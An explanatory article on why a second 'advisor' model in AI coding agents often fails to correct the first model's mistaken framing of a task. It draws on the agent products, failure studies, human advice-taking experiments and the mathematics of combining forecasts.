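# When consulting a second model fails to catch the first model's mistaken framing

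## What a consultation step is and what a framing error is

An AI agent is a language model that works through a task in many steps instead of answering once. A program gives the model the user's request and a set of tools. Each tool is an action, such as searching a folder, editing a file or running a test, that the model can trigger by writing a command. The program carries out each command and adds the result to the transcript, a record of the request, the model's messages, its tool calls and their results. The model reads the transcript, picks its next action, and continues until it declares the task finished. The code-hosting company GitHub describes the usual cycle for coding agents as assessing the task, drafting a plan, implementing it, testing it and repeating where needed.

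A consultation step is a point in this cycle where a second model, the advisor, gives advice before the work continues. The first model does the task, asks for the advice and makes the final decision.

One reason to add such a step is cost. *The advisor strategy* (2026), a product announcement from Anthropic, argues that a cheaper model can do the whole task and consult an expensive one only on decisions it cannot reasonably make alone. In Anthropic's tests on BrowseComp, a web-search benchmark, its small model Claude Haiku 4.5 scored 19.7% alone and 41.2% with the larger Claude Opus 4.6 as its advisor. GitHub gives a different reason, which is that a model reviewing its own work has the same training, and so the same blind spots, as when it produced the work.

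An average score does not show which errors the advisor corrected, though. An advisor could raise the score considerably by catching oversights while missing every case where the first model misunderstood the problem.

### Two designs in use

Anthropic released its advisor tool in April 2026. According to the technical documentation, Anthropic's *Advisor tool*, a consultation runs as follows:

1. The first model calls a tool named "advisor". The input of the call is always empty, so the first model chooses only the moment.
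2. Anthropic's server assembles what the advisor will read. It takes the full transcript, including the developer's standing instructions, the definitions of the tools and whatever the first model has written so far in the current turn, and passes all of it on as quoted material.
3. The advisor writes its guidance under separate instructions from Anthropic. It has no tools, so it cannot open a file or run a test.
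4. The server drops the advisor's thinking and inserts only the advice into the transcript, typically 400 to 700 tokens (word fragments). The first model carries on from there.

Although the call's input is empty, the first model can pose a question by writing it just before the call, because the advisor reads the whole transcript. The advisor must be a Claude model at least as capable as the first model, so both always come from the same developer. In Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, the timing is left to the first model. No setting forces a call, but a user can ask for one in the prompt. Anthropic suggests that developers instruct the first model to call the advisor at several points, including before "committing to an interpretation".

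A developer judging whether the step works cannot always read the advice. When the newest Opus model is the advisor, the advice comes back encrypted, and the server decrypts it for the first model but not for the developer. Claude Opus 4.8 returns its advice in plain text.

In Rubber Duck, a feature of GitHub's command-line coding agent Copilot CLI, a second model reviews the first model's work. GitHub (2026) made the feature generally available in June, after an experimental phase. GitHub's *About the rubber duck agent* describes the process. The first model sends its current plan, design, code or tests to an advisor, which Copilot picks from a different AI developer. A Claude session gets a GPT model, and a GPT session gets a Claude model, a pairing that GitHub (2026) added in May. The advisor can search and read the codebase but cannot edit files or run commands that change anything. It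 returns a list of blocking issues, non-blocking issues and suggestions, each with a proposed fix, or states that it found no problems. The first model then decides what to do with the list.

GitHub instructs the first model to consult Rubber Duck after planning a substantial change, in the middle of complex work, after writing tests, and when it keeps failing. The first model usually skips this step for small changes. Rubber Duck is a subagent, a helper that the first model starts for one piece of work, and GitHub gives every subagent its own context window (the text a model can take into account). From GitHub's description, Rubber Duck appears to work from what the first model passes to it and what it then looks up itself.

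An advisor in Anthropic's tool receives the user's own words, but it cannot open a relevant file that the first model never opened. Rubber Duck can open the file, but much of its information about the task comes from a plan that the first model wrote.

### Slips, missing knowledge and framing errors

In an invented example, a shop runs a script every night that adds up the day's orders and emails the total to the owner. The owner complains that last night's total was too high. The report gave $18,240, while the shop's accounts show $17,100. An agent opens the script, notices that it rounds each of the night's 600 order lines to the nearest cent before adding them, and decides that rounding caused the error. It asks an advisor which rounding rule to use. The advisor correctly answers that the script should add the exact amounts and round once at the end. The agent makes the change and the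 tests pass, but the next report is also too high because the script never subtracts refunds, which are stored in a separate table that the agent did not open.

The advice was correct, but it answered a question whose answer could not help. Checking the owner's figures would have revealed this. Rounding to the nearest cent can shift each line by at most half a cent, so 600 lines can produce an error of at most $3, but the report was off by $1,140.

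An agent's framing is its view of what the problem is, what caused it and what would count as a solution. A framing error is a framing so wrong that even a perfect answer to the question asked would leave the task unsolved. Two other kinds of error look similar to someone who sees only the final report, because they also make it wrong.

Suppose the agent had understood that refunds were missing but subtracted the wrong day's refunds. That would be an execution error, because the plan was right but the code didn't follow it. A reviewer could find the error by comparing the code with the plan.

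Or suppose the agent knew it had to subtract refunds, but not that the shop's payment provider stores them as negative amounts, which means subtracting them raises the total. The agent is missing knowledge that an advisor familiar with the provider can supply, and a careful agent may realise it needs to ask.

To catch a framing error, the advisor has to set the agent's question aside and consider whether it was the right one to ask. The line between a framing error and a gap in knowledge is not always sharp. The agent may have settled on rounding because it did not know that a refunds table existed. This is still a framing error, and not just a gap in knowledge, because the agent's question does not prompt the advisor to fill that gap.

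### How often agents get the problem wrong

In *Failure as a Process*, Zhao, Li and colleagues (2026) sort agents' errors into kinds similar to these, though no large study uses exactly the same ones. They examined 1,184 failed runs on Terminal-Bench, a set of command-line tasks, and identified the error that decided the outcome of each run. A language model drafted the labels and two people checked every one. In 30.7% of the failures, the agent had acted on an unverified assumption about the task or its surroundings. In 24.0% it lacked some knowledge of the subject or the tools, and in 8.8% it chose a sound strategy but executed it badly. Most of the rest involved forgotten requirements, misread output or obstacles outside the agent's control.

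The largest of these groups also includes other kinds of error, but some of its cases are clear framing errors. In one run, the agent needed to create a shared directory. It tried the administrator command "sudo" and got a message that the program did not exist. It concluded that it lacked permission and created the directory somewhere else. Every later step made sense given that diagnosis.

Zhao and colleagues also looked at what agents did once a run could no longer succeed. In 24% of the failures, the agent noticed that something was wrong but kept trying to fix the wrong cause, and those runs accounted for 39% of all wasted steps. The seven models date from 2025 and newer ones have since surpassed them, so the exact percentages have probably changed.

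More recent models still get many things wrong about their tasks. *From Faulty Claims to Incorrect Patches* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2026) examined 400 runs by four open-weight models, two of them released in August and September 2026, and checked the factual claims in the models' written reasoning against the code and the task description. Claims about what the task required were wrong 5.5% of the time, claims about how the existing code behaved 13.5%, and claims that a particular fix would work 14.7%. The benchmark states its requirements in unusual detail, which must lower the first figure; an owner who writes "the report is too high" gives an agent far less to go on. Still, the results suggest that a framing error in coding will more often concern the cause of a problem than what the user wants, as with the revenue agent, which correctly understood that the owner wanted a correct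 total.

The most direct counts of how often a second model corrects such errors come from debates between models. In *Understanding Communication Failures in Multi-Agent LLM Systems*, Pitre, Hou and colleagues (2026) gave medical, financial, ethical, general-knowledge and programming tasks to groups of models, typically three, five or seven. In most set-ups, each model first answered alone. In later rounds, up to five, it read the others' answers, explanations and stated confidence, then answered again. Of 7,300 runs, 3,543 ended wrong, and 3,211 of those had lasted more than one round. Pitre and colleagues had a small language model summarise each of these 3,211 failures and label what had gone wrong, with as many labels per run as the evidence supported. Three people annotated each run in a sample of 200. The automatic labels scored 0.84 against the annotators' agreed verdicts on the detailed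 categories, where 1 would mean no missing or superfluous labels.

Models misinterpreted the question in 351 of the failed runs, or 10.9%. A persistent wrong framing appeared in 1,993, or 62.1%, and was the most common of the detailed labels. This label applies only when a correction or a competing view came up and the models still kept the original flawed view. In 1,067 runs, the group stuck to an early answer or interpretation. In 697, a model offered a correction, but the others adopted too little of it to change the outcome.

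Pitre and colleagues compared the failures with 500 debates that ended correctly. They found a persistent wrong framing in 8% of the successes and 60% of the comparable failures, while errors of reasoning or task understanding appeared in 35% of both. The gap between 8% and 60% needs some caution, because the labelling model was given the outcome of the failed runs but not of the others. Also, a group that keeps a wrong framing to the end will seldom be right, so the label partly restates the failure. The finding about recovery supports the same conclusion, though it is open to a similar objection. Groups corrected misread questions and unsupported assumptions fairly easily, but a framing that had survived one challenge was often still there in the last round.

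Using more models, assigning them roles, adding a supervisor, or choosing different models had no detectable effect on wrong framings. But on two sets of questions that require combining several facts, letting the models retrieve source texts made wrong framings less common and cut the failure rate from 74.6% to 36.4%.

The models in these debates had between 3 and 120 billion parameters and were well behind today's best, so the percentages are weak evidence about a frontier agent with a strong advisor. Also, in a debate, unlike a consultation, no single model is responsible for the task. But debate is more favourable in one respect, because the debaters generally answer once before they see anyone else's view. Neither the advisor tool nor Rubber Duck requires the advisor to do this.

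### What it takes for advice to correct a framing

For the advisor to rescue the revenue report, five things have to go right.

- The advisor would not make the same error itself. If it, too, would look at the script and think of rounding first, its agreement adds nothing. Rubber Duck addresses this by taking the advisor from another developer, with some gain on a coding benchmark, and Anthropic's tool by requiring an advisor at least as capable as the first model.

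- The first model does not lead the advisor into the error. An advisor that would have thought of refunds on its own may still accept the rounding story when it reads a transcript full of rounding, or a plan that begins with it. A wrong assumption that both models rely on is a shared premise, whether both would have made it or one passed it to the other.

- The advisor can see evidence against the framing. In the example there are two pieces. The owner's totals are in the request, so an advisor that reads the transcript can notice that $1,140 is far too much for rounding. The refunds table is in the shop's system, where only an advisor with some means of looking would find it.

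- The first model asks in time. Zhao and colleagues put the decisive error at step 7 in the median failed run and the first visible sign of trouble at about step 16. An agent that waits for such a sign before it consults has often built a good deal on the mistake already. A review of the finished plan comes earlier, but even then the agent has made its diagnosis.

- The first model acts on the advice. In both products it has the last word, and an agent that replies to "check the refunds" by improving its rounding has gained nothing. There is encouraging evidence on this point. Wang and colleagues traced 127 of 188 incorrect patches to at least one false claim in the model's reasoning. They replayed the runs to just before the end, told the model which claim was false and what was true, and asked for a revision. The model fixed the linked defect in 89.0% of cases, though only 11.5% of these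 corrections made the whole task succeed, partly because other defects remained. The corrections came from people who had already worked out why the patch failed. An advisor has to find the false claim first, and among all the false claims in the failed runs only about one in 26 had led to a defect.

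## What experiments on people show about taking advice

Since the mid-1990s, psychologists have studied the last condition on that list, whether the one who asks for advice acts on it. Most of their participants guessed calories and dates, which is very different from an agent editing a script. The experiments are still useful for building a consultation step because they measure separately how far people move towards advice and whether moving improved their answers.

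### The judge-advisor experiment

Sniezek and Buckley introduced the judge-advisor experiment in 1995. Treffenstädt (2017), in *The Consequences of Disregarding Advice in Judge-Advisor Systems*, explains that they wanted to study the ordinary case in which one person consults another but keeps the decision. Earlier research had looked at equal partners deciding together or at individuals deciding alone. In the usual version of their design, one participant, the judge, answers a question alone, sees an advisor's answer, and then gives a final answer. When one model consults another, the first model has the judge's role and the second has the advisor's.

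Most later experiments ask for a number, because a number shows how far the judge moved. The standard measure is the weight of advice:

weight of advice = (final estimate − first estimate) / (advice − first estimate)

*Receiving Other People's Advice* (Yaniv, 2004) reports an experiment in which students estimated the dates of historical events. In its sample question, a student, called the judge, has answered 1905 for the year the Suez Canal opened and learns that an advisor said 1830. If the judge then settles on 1890, the answer has moved 15 years out of a possible 75, so the weight of advice is (1890 − 1905) / (1830 − 1905) = 0.2. Staying at 1905 would give a weight of 0, and switching to 1830 would give a weight of 1. The canal opened in 1869, so moving toward the advice helps in this case. A weight of 0.2 reduces the judge's error from 36 years to 21, and a weight of 0.5 reduces it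 to less than two.

The formula for weight of advice doesn't include the true answer, so a high weight can be a mistake. It is also undefined when the advice equals the first estimate, because its denominator is the difference between the two. Researchers have to leave such cases out, so weight of advice describes only how people handle disagreement. It can't be calculated when an advisor confirms a wrong answer, which is what happens when a first model and its advisor share a mistaken premise.

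Treffenstädt notes that when the task is a choice between options, researchers usually count how often the judge's final choice matches the advice. That measure has a different weakness, because it also counts judges who had already made the same choice before seeing the advice.

### How far people move towards advice

In *Taking Advice*, Harvey and Fischer (1997) gave people a low, medium or high level of training in predicting values from clues. In a test session, they stopped giving feedback and offered advice. Participants moved their estimates only about 20 to 30% of the way towards the advisor's. They took more advice from advisors with more experience than themselves, but even experienced participants took some from novices, apparently because they were reluctant to turn down help. Experienced participants also took about twice as much advice on the most important judgments, which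 Harvey and Fischer read as a wish to share responsibility. So people sometimes take advice for reasons other than thinking it is right.

Egocentric discounting is the tendency to give one's own opinion more weight, relative to advice, than accuracy warrants. Yaniv and Kleinberger (2000) built their account of advice-taking around it in *Advice Taking in Decision Making*. In their first study, students estimated 15 dates, such as the year the Dead Sea Scrolls were first discovered. They then saw another estimate for each date and answered again. They earned 12 shekels (about $3.60), plus one shekel for every estimate that was more accurate than average, which gave them a reason to use the advice well. Participants noticed whether advice was good or poor, but they discounted both kinds. They quickly formed opinions of advisors, and a good reputation seemed easier to lose than to gain.

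Yaniv later ran a very similar experiment with 30 students, each of whom received the estimate of a randomly chosen student for every question. The average weight of advice was 0.27, and 28 of the 30 judges averaged below 0.5. The advisors' accuracy didn't justify such low weights, since they were, if anything, slightly more accurate than the judges (off by 49.6 years on average, compared with 56.1). Judges who knew more gave advice less weight (0.20) than those who knew less (0.33), which is reasonable, though both weights were still below 0.5.

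The judges lost little accuracy by discounting the advice. Even with the low weights, advice reduced their average error from 56.2 to 44.8 years. Yaniv used the correct answers to calculate the best weights, which averaged 0.44. Raising every judge's weight by the difference between the judges' average and 0.44 would have cut the remaining error by only another 3 to 6%, a gain too small to distinguish from chance. He concluded that most of the benefit comes from considering a second opinion at all, and that its exact weight matters much less. This applies to numerical estimates, where a judge who moves slightly toward the advice gets part of the benefit.

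More recent estimates of the average weight are somewhat higher. *Advice taking when the stakes are high* (Løhre and Halkjelsvik, 2024) reports that a 2023 meta-analysis of 129 datasets, covering more than 17,000 people, found an average of 0.39. The average was 0.48 when judges believed the advisor's advice was of high quality and 0.32 when they believed it was poor. The meta-analysis could not rule out publication bias, so the true average may be a little lower.

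### Advice on a game show

Nearly all of these results come from laboratories, where little is at stake and the judge never meets the advisor. Løhre and Halkjelsvik looked for the same behaviour on *Alle mot 1* ("All against 1"), a Norwegian television game show. Contestants estimate things like how many metres a cow walks in 24 hours, and win a round if they come closer to the truth than viewers' average answer. They can win up to 100,000 kroner, about $10,000. A contestant can ask for another estimate three times in an episode, once from friends or family, once from celebrities in the studio and once from viewers in their hometown, whose answers the show averages.

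The 49 contestants gave advice an average weight of 0.58, so they leaned slightly towards the advisor. It isn't clear why. The show differs from the laboratory in many ways: contestants choose when to ask, they face some of their advisors in front of an audience, and the questions are very hard. A hometown average also deserves more weight than one person's guess. High stakes don't seem to explain the result, because contestants who had more money at stake in the final round did not give advice more weight. Choosing when to ask doesn't seem to explain it either, because the weight was no higher in the early rounds, when contestants could save their requests for difficult questions, than in the last two, when most were using up what they had left. The result does at least show that egocentric discounting is not a fixed property of people. A designer who copies the judge-advisor set-up with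 a language model should not assume that the model will discount advice too.

The contestants gained almost nothing from their openness to advice. Their average error was 22% of the answer scale. It would also have been 22% if they had ignored all the advice or adopted all of it, and 21% if they had always taken the midpoint between their own guess and the advisor's. Løhre and Halkjelsvik found that this was because the two guesses were usually wrong in the same direction. In 71 of 147 consultations, contestant and advisor had both guessed too high, and in 46 both had guessed too low, so every point between their guesses was also too high or too low. Their guesses fell on opposite sides of the truth only 30 times.

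Contestants and advisors had locked in their guesses separately, within the same 30 seconds, so the advisors did not copy the contestants' error. Most people's intuitions about cows and skateboarders seem to go wrong in the same direction, much as two models might both think of rounding first. Persuading the judge to take more advice does not correct an error that the advisor shares.

### What an average weight hides

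An average weight of 0.39 could come from 100 judges who each move 39% of the way toward the advice, or from 61 who ignore it and 39 who adopt it completely.

Real data tend towards the second pattern, with a third group who average their own estimate and the advice. On the game show, 12% of the weights were exactly 0, 22% were exactly 1, and another 22% were close to the midpoint. In the laboratory studies that Løhre and Halkjelsvik compare with theirs, judges ignored the advice completely in 25 to 60% of cases and adopted it completely in 2 to 13%. Yaniv's 450 answers were similarly spread, with a weight of 0.3 or lower in 58% of them, 0.7 or higher in 22%, and in between in the remaining fifth.

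For dates and calories, this mainly affects how we describe people. It matters much more for framings, because there is often no midpoint between them. In the revenue report example, an advisor might tell the agent to look for refunds. The agent can't move 39% of the way towards that advice, because it either opens the refunds table or doesn't. If it opens the table in 39% of runs, the advice corrects at most 39% of the reports.

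An average also mixes good advice with bad. In Yaniv's third study, the computer generated advice by adding a fixed number of years to the judge's own estimate or subtracting it. Half of the advice pointed towards the truth and half away from it. The more knowledgeable judges gave the helpful advice weights of 0.27 to 0.33, depending on how far it was from their own estimate, and the unhelpful advice 0.18 to 0.29. They could evidently tell the two apart, but not well. Raising both weights by the same amount would not make them any better at it. For a consultation step, the corresponding figures are how often the first model adopts right advice and how often it adopts wrong advice, and a single "acceptance rate" hides the difference between them.

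### Distant advice tends to count for less

In another of his studies, Yaniv varied how far the advice was from the judge's first estimate. For each question, the computer picked a real student's estimate that was near the judge's, far from it or in between. The more knowledgeable judges gave near advice a weight of 0.33, intermediate advice 0.27 and far advice 0.17. The less knowledgeable judges gave far advice a weight of 0.49, slightly more than they gave near advice.

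Yaniv and Milyavsky, in *Using Advice from Multiple Sources to Revise and Improve Judgments*, found something similar when judges received two, four or eight opinions at once. The judges tended to use the opinions close to their own and ignore the distant ones. Yaniv and Milyavsky calculated that judges would have been more accurate if they had dropped the opinions furthest from the consensus of the whole set. Because judges instead measured distance from their own opinion, a judge who was the outlier would discard the opinions that could have revealed this.

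If the same holds for diagnoses, framing errors would be hard to correct through advice, because "rounding is not the cause" is much further from what the agent already thinks than advice about which rounding rule to use. The comparison is loose, though, because the distance between two diagnoses can't be measured on a scale, and an advisor who proposes a different diagnosis can give a reason for it. The students in these experiments saw only a number, such as "1830", and couldn't tell whether the advisor knew something or was guessing.

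### Why people hold on to their first answer

Yaniv explains egocentric discounting by noting that judges know the reasons for their own estimate but not the reasons for the advisor's. If they weigh each opinion by the evidence they can recall, they will usually favor their own. This would also explain why judges who know more discount advice more, since they have more reasons to recall.

A consultation step can produce a similar imbalance. In Anthropic's tool, advice of a few hundred words is added to a transcript already full of the first model's reasoning. Experiments on models would be needed to show whether they discount advice for this reason.

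Others have suggested anchoring, the tendency of an estimate to stay close to the first number a person had in mind. The evidence for this explanation is weaker. Liberman (2011) points to work by Harvey and Harries (2004), in which a judge's earlier estimate seemed to have an influence that lasted longer than anchoring effects typically do. Treffenstädt also concludes that studies comparing the explanations favour others over anchoring, including the explanation that people believe their own judgment is better than average.

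Yaniv's account also has difficulties. Liberman reports that Soll and Mannes (2011) tested both the idea that people have better access to their own reasons and the idea that they are overconfident, and that neither adequately explained the results.

Discounting advice may not be a mistake, or may be one only in the laboratory. *Behavioural responses to advice contexts* argues that people in these experiments would earn more by taking more advice, but that outside the laboratory too much trust can have very bad results. A commenter on Cognition and Culture's *Decision-making for a social world* gives an evolutionary version of the argument, that a person's own thinking works in that person's interest, whereas other people may want to mislead. The advisors in the experiments were fellow students with no motive to deceive, but judges may still be as cautious as they usually are.

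This argument is hard to test directly, but some results fit it. For example, advisors easily lose a good reputation. In the meta-analysis, judges gave a weight of 0.37 to advisors whom the researchers had described neutrally and 0.32 to advisors who seemed poor, so they apparently treated a stranger almost like a bad advisor.

The explanations matter to a designer because they suggest different remedies. If judges lack the advisor's reasons, the advisor should supply them. If the first answer acts as an anchor, judges should get the advice before they form one. If judges are being cautious, they need a reason to trust this particular advisor, such as a record of how often its advice has been right. It would be unwise to rely on any one of these on the present evidence.

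### Taking advice before forming an opinion

Yaniv and Choshen-Hillel (2011), in *Exploiting the Wisdom of Others to Make Better Decisions*, tested the remedy of giving people advice before they form their own opinion. Participants estimated the calories in various foods. Some saw the name of the food, gave their own estimate, and then received five estimates from other people. The rest saw only a letter in place of the name, as in "one serving of K", so they could not form their own opinion. They received six estimates from people who had known what the food was.

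The participants who didn't know what they were judging gave more accurate estimates, which were off by 66.0 calories on average, compared with 76.2 for those who knew. They were also less confident, putting the chance that an estimate was within 15% of the truth at 47%, compared with 56%.

The difference came from how the two groups used the advice. Participants who had given their own estimate kept it unchanged in 52.5% of cases. Those who saw only the letter kept to the first estimate on their list in 12.3% of cases, and stayed closer to the average of all six. That average was off by about 55 calories, which was better than either group's estimates. Yaniv and Choshen-Hillel also calculated that the average of two random opinions would have been off by 74.1 calories, so the participants who knew the food did about as well with six opinions as they could have done by averaging two.

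Two more studies examined what caused the harm. In Study 2, nobody had to state a first estimate, and the only remaining difference was whether participants saw the name of the food. In Study 3, participants who had started with a letter instead of the name learned the name after they answered and could then revise.

| | Average error, name shown | Average error, name hidden | Confidence, name shown | Confidence, name hidden |
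|---|---|---|---|---|
| Study 1: own estimate first | 76.2 | 66.0 | 56% | 47% |
| Study 2: no first estimate asked for | 76.0 | 66.1 | 56% | 48% |
| Study 3: name hidden at first | 78.2 | 63.9 | 58% | 44% |
| Study 3: after learning the name | – | 66.2 | – | 60% |

The second study makes it unlikely that writing down an answer causes the effect. Knowing the food was enough, presumably because people form an estimate even when nobody asks for one, and then favour advice close to it. In the third study, participants changed their answer in about 80% of cases after learning the name. Their accuracy stayed about the same, but their confidence rose from 44% to 60%.

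In these studies, getting the advice first helped because judges had five or six independent opinions to average, so the result may not apply to a first model with one advisor. A judge who knows nothing and has only one advisor can only repeat what the advisor said, and a single opinion was off by 91.2 calories on average, which is worse than anything in the table. The first model also has to read the task to do it, and it usually has a diagnosis by the time it asks for advice. If models resemble people in this respect, the second study is a reason to doubt that telling the model not to write the diagnosis down would help much.

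Yaniv and Choshen-Hillel acknowledge that hiding the question is more useful as an experimental tool than as a practical method. They also note that holding back one's own opinion matters less when the judge is more expert than the advisors.

### Advice selected to agree

In most of the experiments described so far, the advice did not depend on the judge's own estimate. The exceptions were Yaniv's two studies of distance, in which the computer picked or made up advice that was either near the judge's estimate or far from it. In *Spurious Consensus and Opinion Revision*, Yaniv, Choshen-Hillel and Milyavsky (2009) studied what happens when judges receive advice chosen because it agrees with them.

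The task was again to estimate the calories in foods such as a cup of yogurt or a bowl of cooked rice. Participants gave an estimate and stated how confident they were. They then saw three advisors' estimates and could revise their own. Afterwards they stated their confidence again and decided whether to bet on their accuracy. They knew that accurate answers would earn them a bonus.

The experiment varied how the three estimates were chosen, and participants read a description of the method on the screen, which Overcoming Bias' *Echo Chamber Confidence* quotes. In half of the trials, they read that the estimates were drawn at random from a pool of 100 made by earlier participants. In the other half, they read that the estimates came "from those closest to your own initial opinion" in such a pool, so they could tell that the agreement was artificial.

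An invented example shows why estimates selected for being close to the judge's own are of so little use. Suppose a bowl of rice has 200 calories and a judge guesses 300. The three closest guesses in the pool might be 290, 300 and 310. Averaging them with the judge's own guess gives 300 again, so the judge learns nothing. If the judge had guessed 150, the three closest guesses would have been near 150 and would have seemed just as reassuring. Three random guesses might be 120, 210 and 330. These vary widely, but averaging them with the judge's guess of 300 gives 240, which reduces the error from 100 calories to 40.

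Participants became more confident after seeing estimates selected to agree with their own, but not after seeing random ones. They also bet on their answers more often with the selected estimates, by 58% to 42%. Yet their final estimates were more accurate when the advice was random. Yaniv and colleagues suggest that people pay attention to whether opinions are consistent and neglect what they know about why they are consistent.

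The selected estimates were closer to the judge's own than the random ones were, and they also had a different header. The agreement is the more plausible cause of the higher confidence, because the header revealed that someone had picked the advice for its agreement, which should make a sensible reader less confident. The warning was probably too weak to cancel the effect of the agreement.

If people are right more often than chance and form their opinions separately, the accurate ones will tend to agree with each other. Someone who never learns the correct answers can therefore reasonably use agreement as a rough sign of accuracy. *Psychology of advisor choice* describes an experiment in which Pescetelli and Yeung (2021) found that people seem to do this. When participants received no feedback, advisors who agreed with them more often had more influence, although they were no more accurate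 than the others. Relying on agreement becomes a problem when something other than accuracy produces it.

That can easily happen in a consultation step. If an advisor reads a transcript full of rounding and then approves the plan to fix the rounding, its approval is similar to the three selected estimates. The experiment picked out opinions that already existed, whereas the advisor forms its opinion after reading the first model's, but in both cases the test is whether the advice would have been different if the first view had been different. If the advisor would have approved a plan to fix the timezones had the agent blamed those instead, its approval is no evidence about the cause. The approval may still do harm, because an agent or a developer who feels surer of the diagnosis has less reason to keep looking.

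How much harm it does depends on whether models, and the people who supervise them, respond to agreement as these participants did. The experiment also gives reason to doubt one easy precaution, telling the first model that its advisor has seen its reasoning and may have been influenced by it. A similar warning was not enough for the participants, who were shown it whenever the advice was selected to agree with them.

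### When the question itself is wrong

In all of these experiments, the experimenter also chose the question, so the judge and advisor shared a correct framing by design. A judge asked when the Suez Canal opened may be wrong by a century, but that is still the right question to answer, and the advisor has answered it too.

The researchers designed the experiments this way because a number is easy to score and a weight can be calculated only if the question is fixed. Yaniv acknowledges that real decisions do not arrive as complete textbook problems, and Yaniv and Milyavsky note that people also seek advice for help with framing a decision and finding options they had not thought of. An advisor in the laboratory can do neither. Treffenstädt points out that in many of these studies the advisor is not even present, and participants receive only numbers that a computer generated or earlier participants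 provided.

Experiments that use choices instead of numerical estimates have the same limitation. Yaniv and Choshen-Hillel cite an experiment by Greitemeyer and Schulz-Hardt (2003) in which participants chose one of three alternatives that the experimenters supplied. Those who had made a first choice were worse at using the opinions of others, so the tendency to hold on to an opinion is not confined to estimates.

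The findings on disagreement are therefore relevant only after an advisor has noticed that the framing is wrong and said so. They show that people often ignore advice altogether and that knowledgeable people may give the least weight to advice far from their own opinion. The findings on agreement apply earlier, when both sides have accepted the same mistake. In the game show, people shared an error without any contact, and in the 2009 experiment, the judge's own opinion determined the advice. Neither shows how often an advisor would question the task itself, because no participant had the opportunity.

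To study the revenue report in this way, an experimenter would need a question with a numerical answer. Asking "What was the total of last night's refunds?" would reveal that refunds matter, which the agent had failed to realise. Asking "How many cents does rounding each line add to the total?" would keep the agent's mistake intact. A judge could then consult five independent advisors, weigh their answers perfectly and get the number of cents exactly right, and the next morning's report would still be more than a thousand dollars too high.

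## Calculating what a second opinion can add

On the game show, contestants and their advisors were usually wrong in the same direction, and the advice hardly improved the contestants' guesses. A short calculation shows why, and a designer can use it to estimate how much a consultation step could help before building one. This section covers numerical estimates first, because the first model can move part of the way towards the advice. Answers that are either right or wrong need a different calculation.

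### Shared and separate error

Suppose the first model and the advisor each add up the shop's orders by hand, and neither knows about refunds. The first model gets $18,243 and the advisor gets $18,235. The right total is $17,100, so the first model is $1,143 too high and the advisor is $1,135 too high. The shared part of both errors is the $1,140 in refunds that both left out. The rest comes from separate slips, which added $3 to the first model's total and took $5 off the advisor's.

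Write c for the shared part, uJ for the first model's separate part (J for "judge") and uA for the advisor's. If the first model gives the advice a weight of w and its own estimate the remaining 1 − w, the error of the result is

(1 − w)(c + uJ) + w(c + uA) = c + (1 − w)uJ + w·uA

The weights add up to 1, so the average includes all of the shared error c, whatever w is. Averaging the two totals gives $18,239. This reduces the separate errors to $1 but leaves the shared error of $1,140 unchanged.

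Comparing the two answers also can't reveal the shared part. The totals differ by $8, and they would still differ by $8 if the shop had never refunded anyone. *Multi-Agent Screening* (2026) likewise notes that comparing the scores a group of models gives to items reveals how each model is biased relative to the others, but not the bias they have in common. Finding the $1,140 requires outside information, such as the shop's accounts.

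Fortuna and Bertalanič (2026), in *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models*, measured how much of the error is shared when the second opinion comes from the same model. They asked 15 open-weight models 529 questions that call for a rough numerical estimate, and collected about 2.5 million answers. They counted a model's average error on a question as shared, since every answer the model gives to it contains that error. For the median model, shared error accounted for 91% of the variation in error. Averaging thirty answers from the same model cut its error by a median of only 1.7%. If the answers had shared no error, averaging thirty of them would have cut it by 74 to 79%.

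They also gave the copies two rounds to read one another's answers and revise their own. In teams of five, disagreement fell by 93% and the shared part hardly changed. The models were small (3 to 72 billion parameters) and ran with their reasoning modes off, so a frontier model might have a smaller shared part, but averaging would still not reduce it.

Two advisors can make the same error without being copies of each other. *Why Are Experts Correlated?* analyses five factors behind the correlation between human experts' judgments and finds that the correlation between the clues they use is central. Experts who look at different clues will still agree if the clues all support the same conclusion. An advisor reading the revenue agent's transcript probably sees clues like these, because the script, the tests and the agent's notes are all about rounding.

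### The best weight on advice

In practice nobody knows the parts of a single error, but a developer can calculate three numbers from many past estimates. The first two are sJ and sA, the typical sizes of the first model's and the advisor's errors, each found by averaging the squared errors and taking the square root. The third is the error correlation, r, which is 0 if the errors are unrelated and 1 if they rise and fall together perfectly. When the two models are equally accurate and the separate parts of their errors are unrelated, r is the shared fraction of the average squared error.

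If neither model leans in one direction overall, the average squared error after taking advice is

(1 − w)²·sJ² + w²·sA² + 2w(1 − w)·r·sJ·sA

To find the weight that makes this smallest, take the derivative with respect to w and set it to zero:

−2(1 − w)·sJ² + 2w·sA² + 2(1 − 2w)·r·sJ·sA = 0

Collecting the terms in w gives the best weight on the advice:

w = (sJ² − r·sJ·sA) / (sJ² + sA² − 2r·sJ·sA)

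The review *Forecast combinations* (2022) traces this method to Bates and Granger, who published it in 1969 for combining pairs of forecasts.

The teaching notes *Combination of Forecasts* point out that if the two models are equally accurate, the best weight is one half, whatever the correlation. The correlation, r, does affect how much averaging helps, because averaging multiplies the typical error by √((1 + r)/2). The error falls by about 22% at r = 0.2 and by about 6% at r = 0.77. A first model that moves exactly halfway towards the advice uses the best weight in both cases, so its weight of advice can't be used to tell which case applies.

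Both values of r have some basis. Spiro (2026), in *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, gives 0.1 to 0.3 as typical for human forecasters and found an average of 0.77 between three older models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. The 0.77 figure may overstate how alike the models are, because surprising events make even good forecasters err in the same direction.

All three of Spiro's models also overestimated, on average, the chance that the answer to a question would be "yes". r does not capture this shared bias, because correlation measures only whether errors vary together. If the shop refunded exactly $1,140 every night, ignoring refunds would shift both models' errors by $1,140 every time, but the correlation between those errors could still be zero.

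An advisor that is less accurate than the first model can still be useful, but only if its errors differ enough from the first model's. When r reaches sJ/sA, the numerator of the formula is zero and the advice should get no weight. Above that value, the weight should be negative. This table uses invented typical errors of 10 for the first model and either 10 or 12 for the advisor.

| Error correlation | Advisor's error 10: error after averaging | Advisor's error 12: best weight | Advisor's error 12: error at best weight | Advisor's error 12: error after averaging |
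|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 7.07 | 0.41 | 7.68 | 7.81 |
| 0.2 | 7.75 | 0.39 | 8.40 | 8.54 |
| 0.77 | 9.41 | 0.13 | 9.95 | 10.35 |
| 0.9 | 9.75 | −0.29 | 9.89 | 10.72 |

For the less accurate advisor, the best weight reaches zero at r = 10/12, or about 0.83. At r = 0.77 the best weight is still positive, but even using it would improve the first model's estimate by only half a percent. Simply averaging the two estimates would give a worse result than using the first model's alone.

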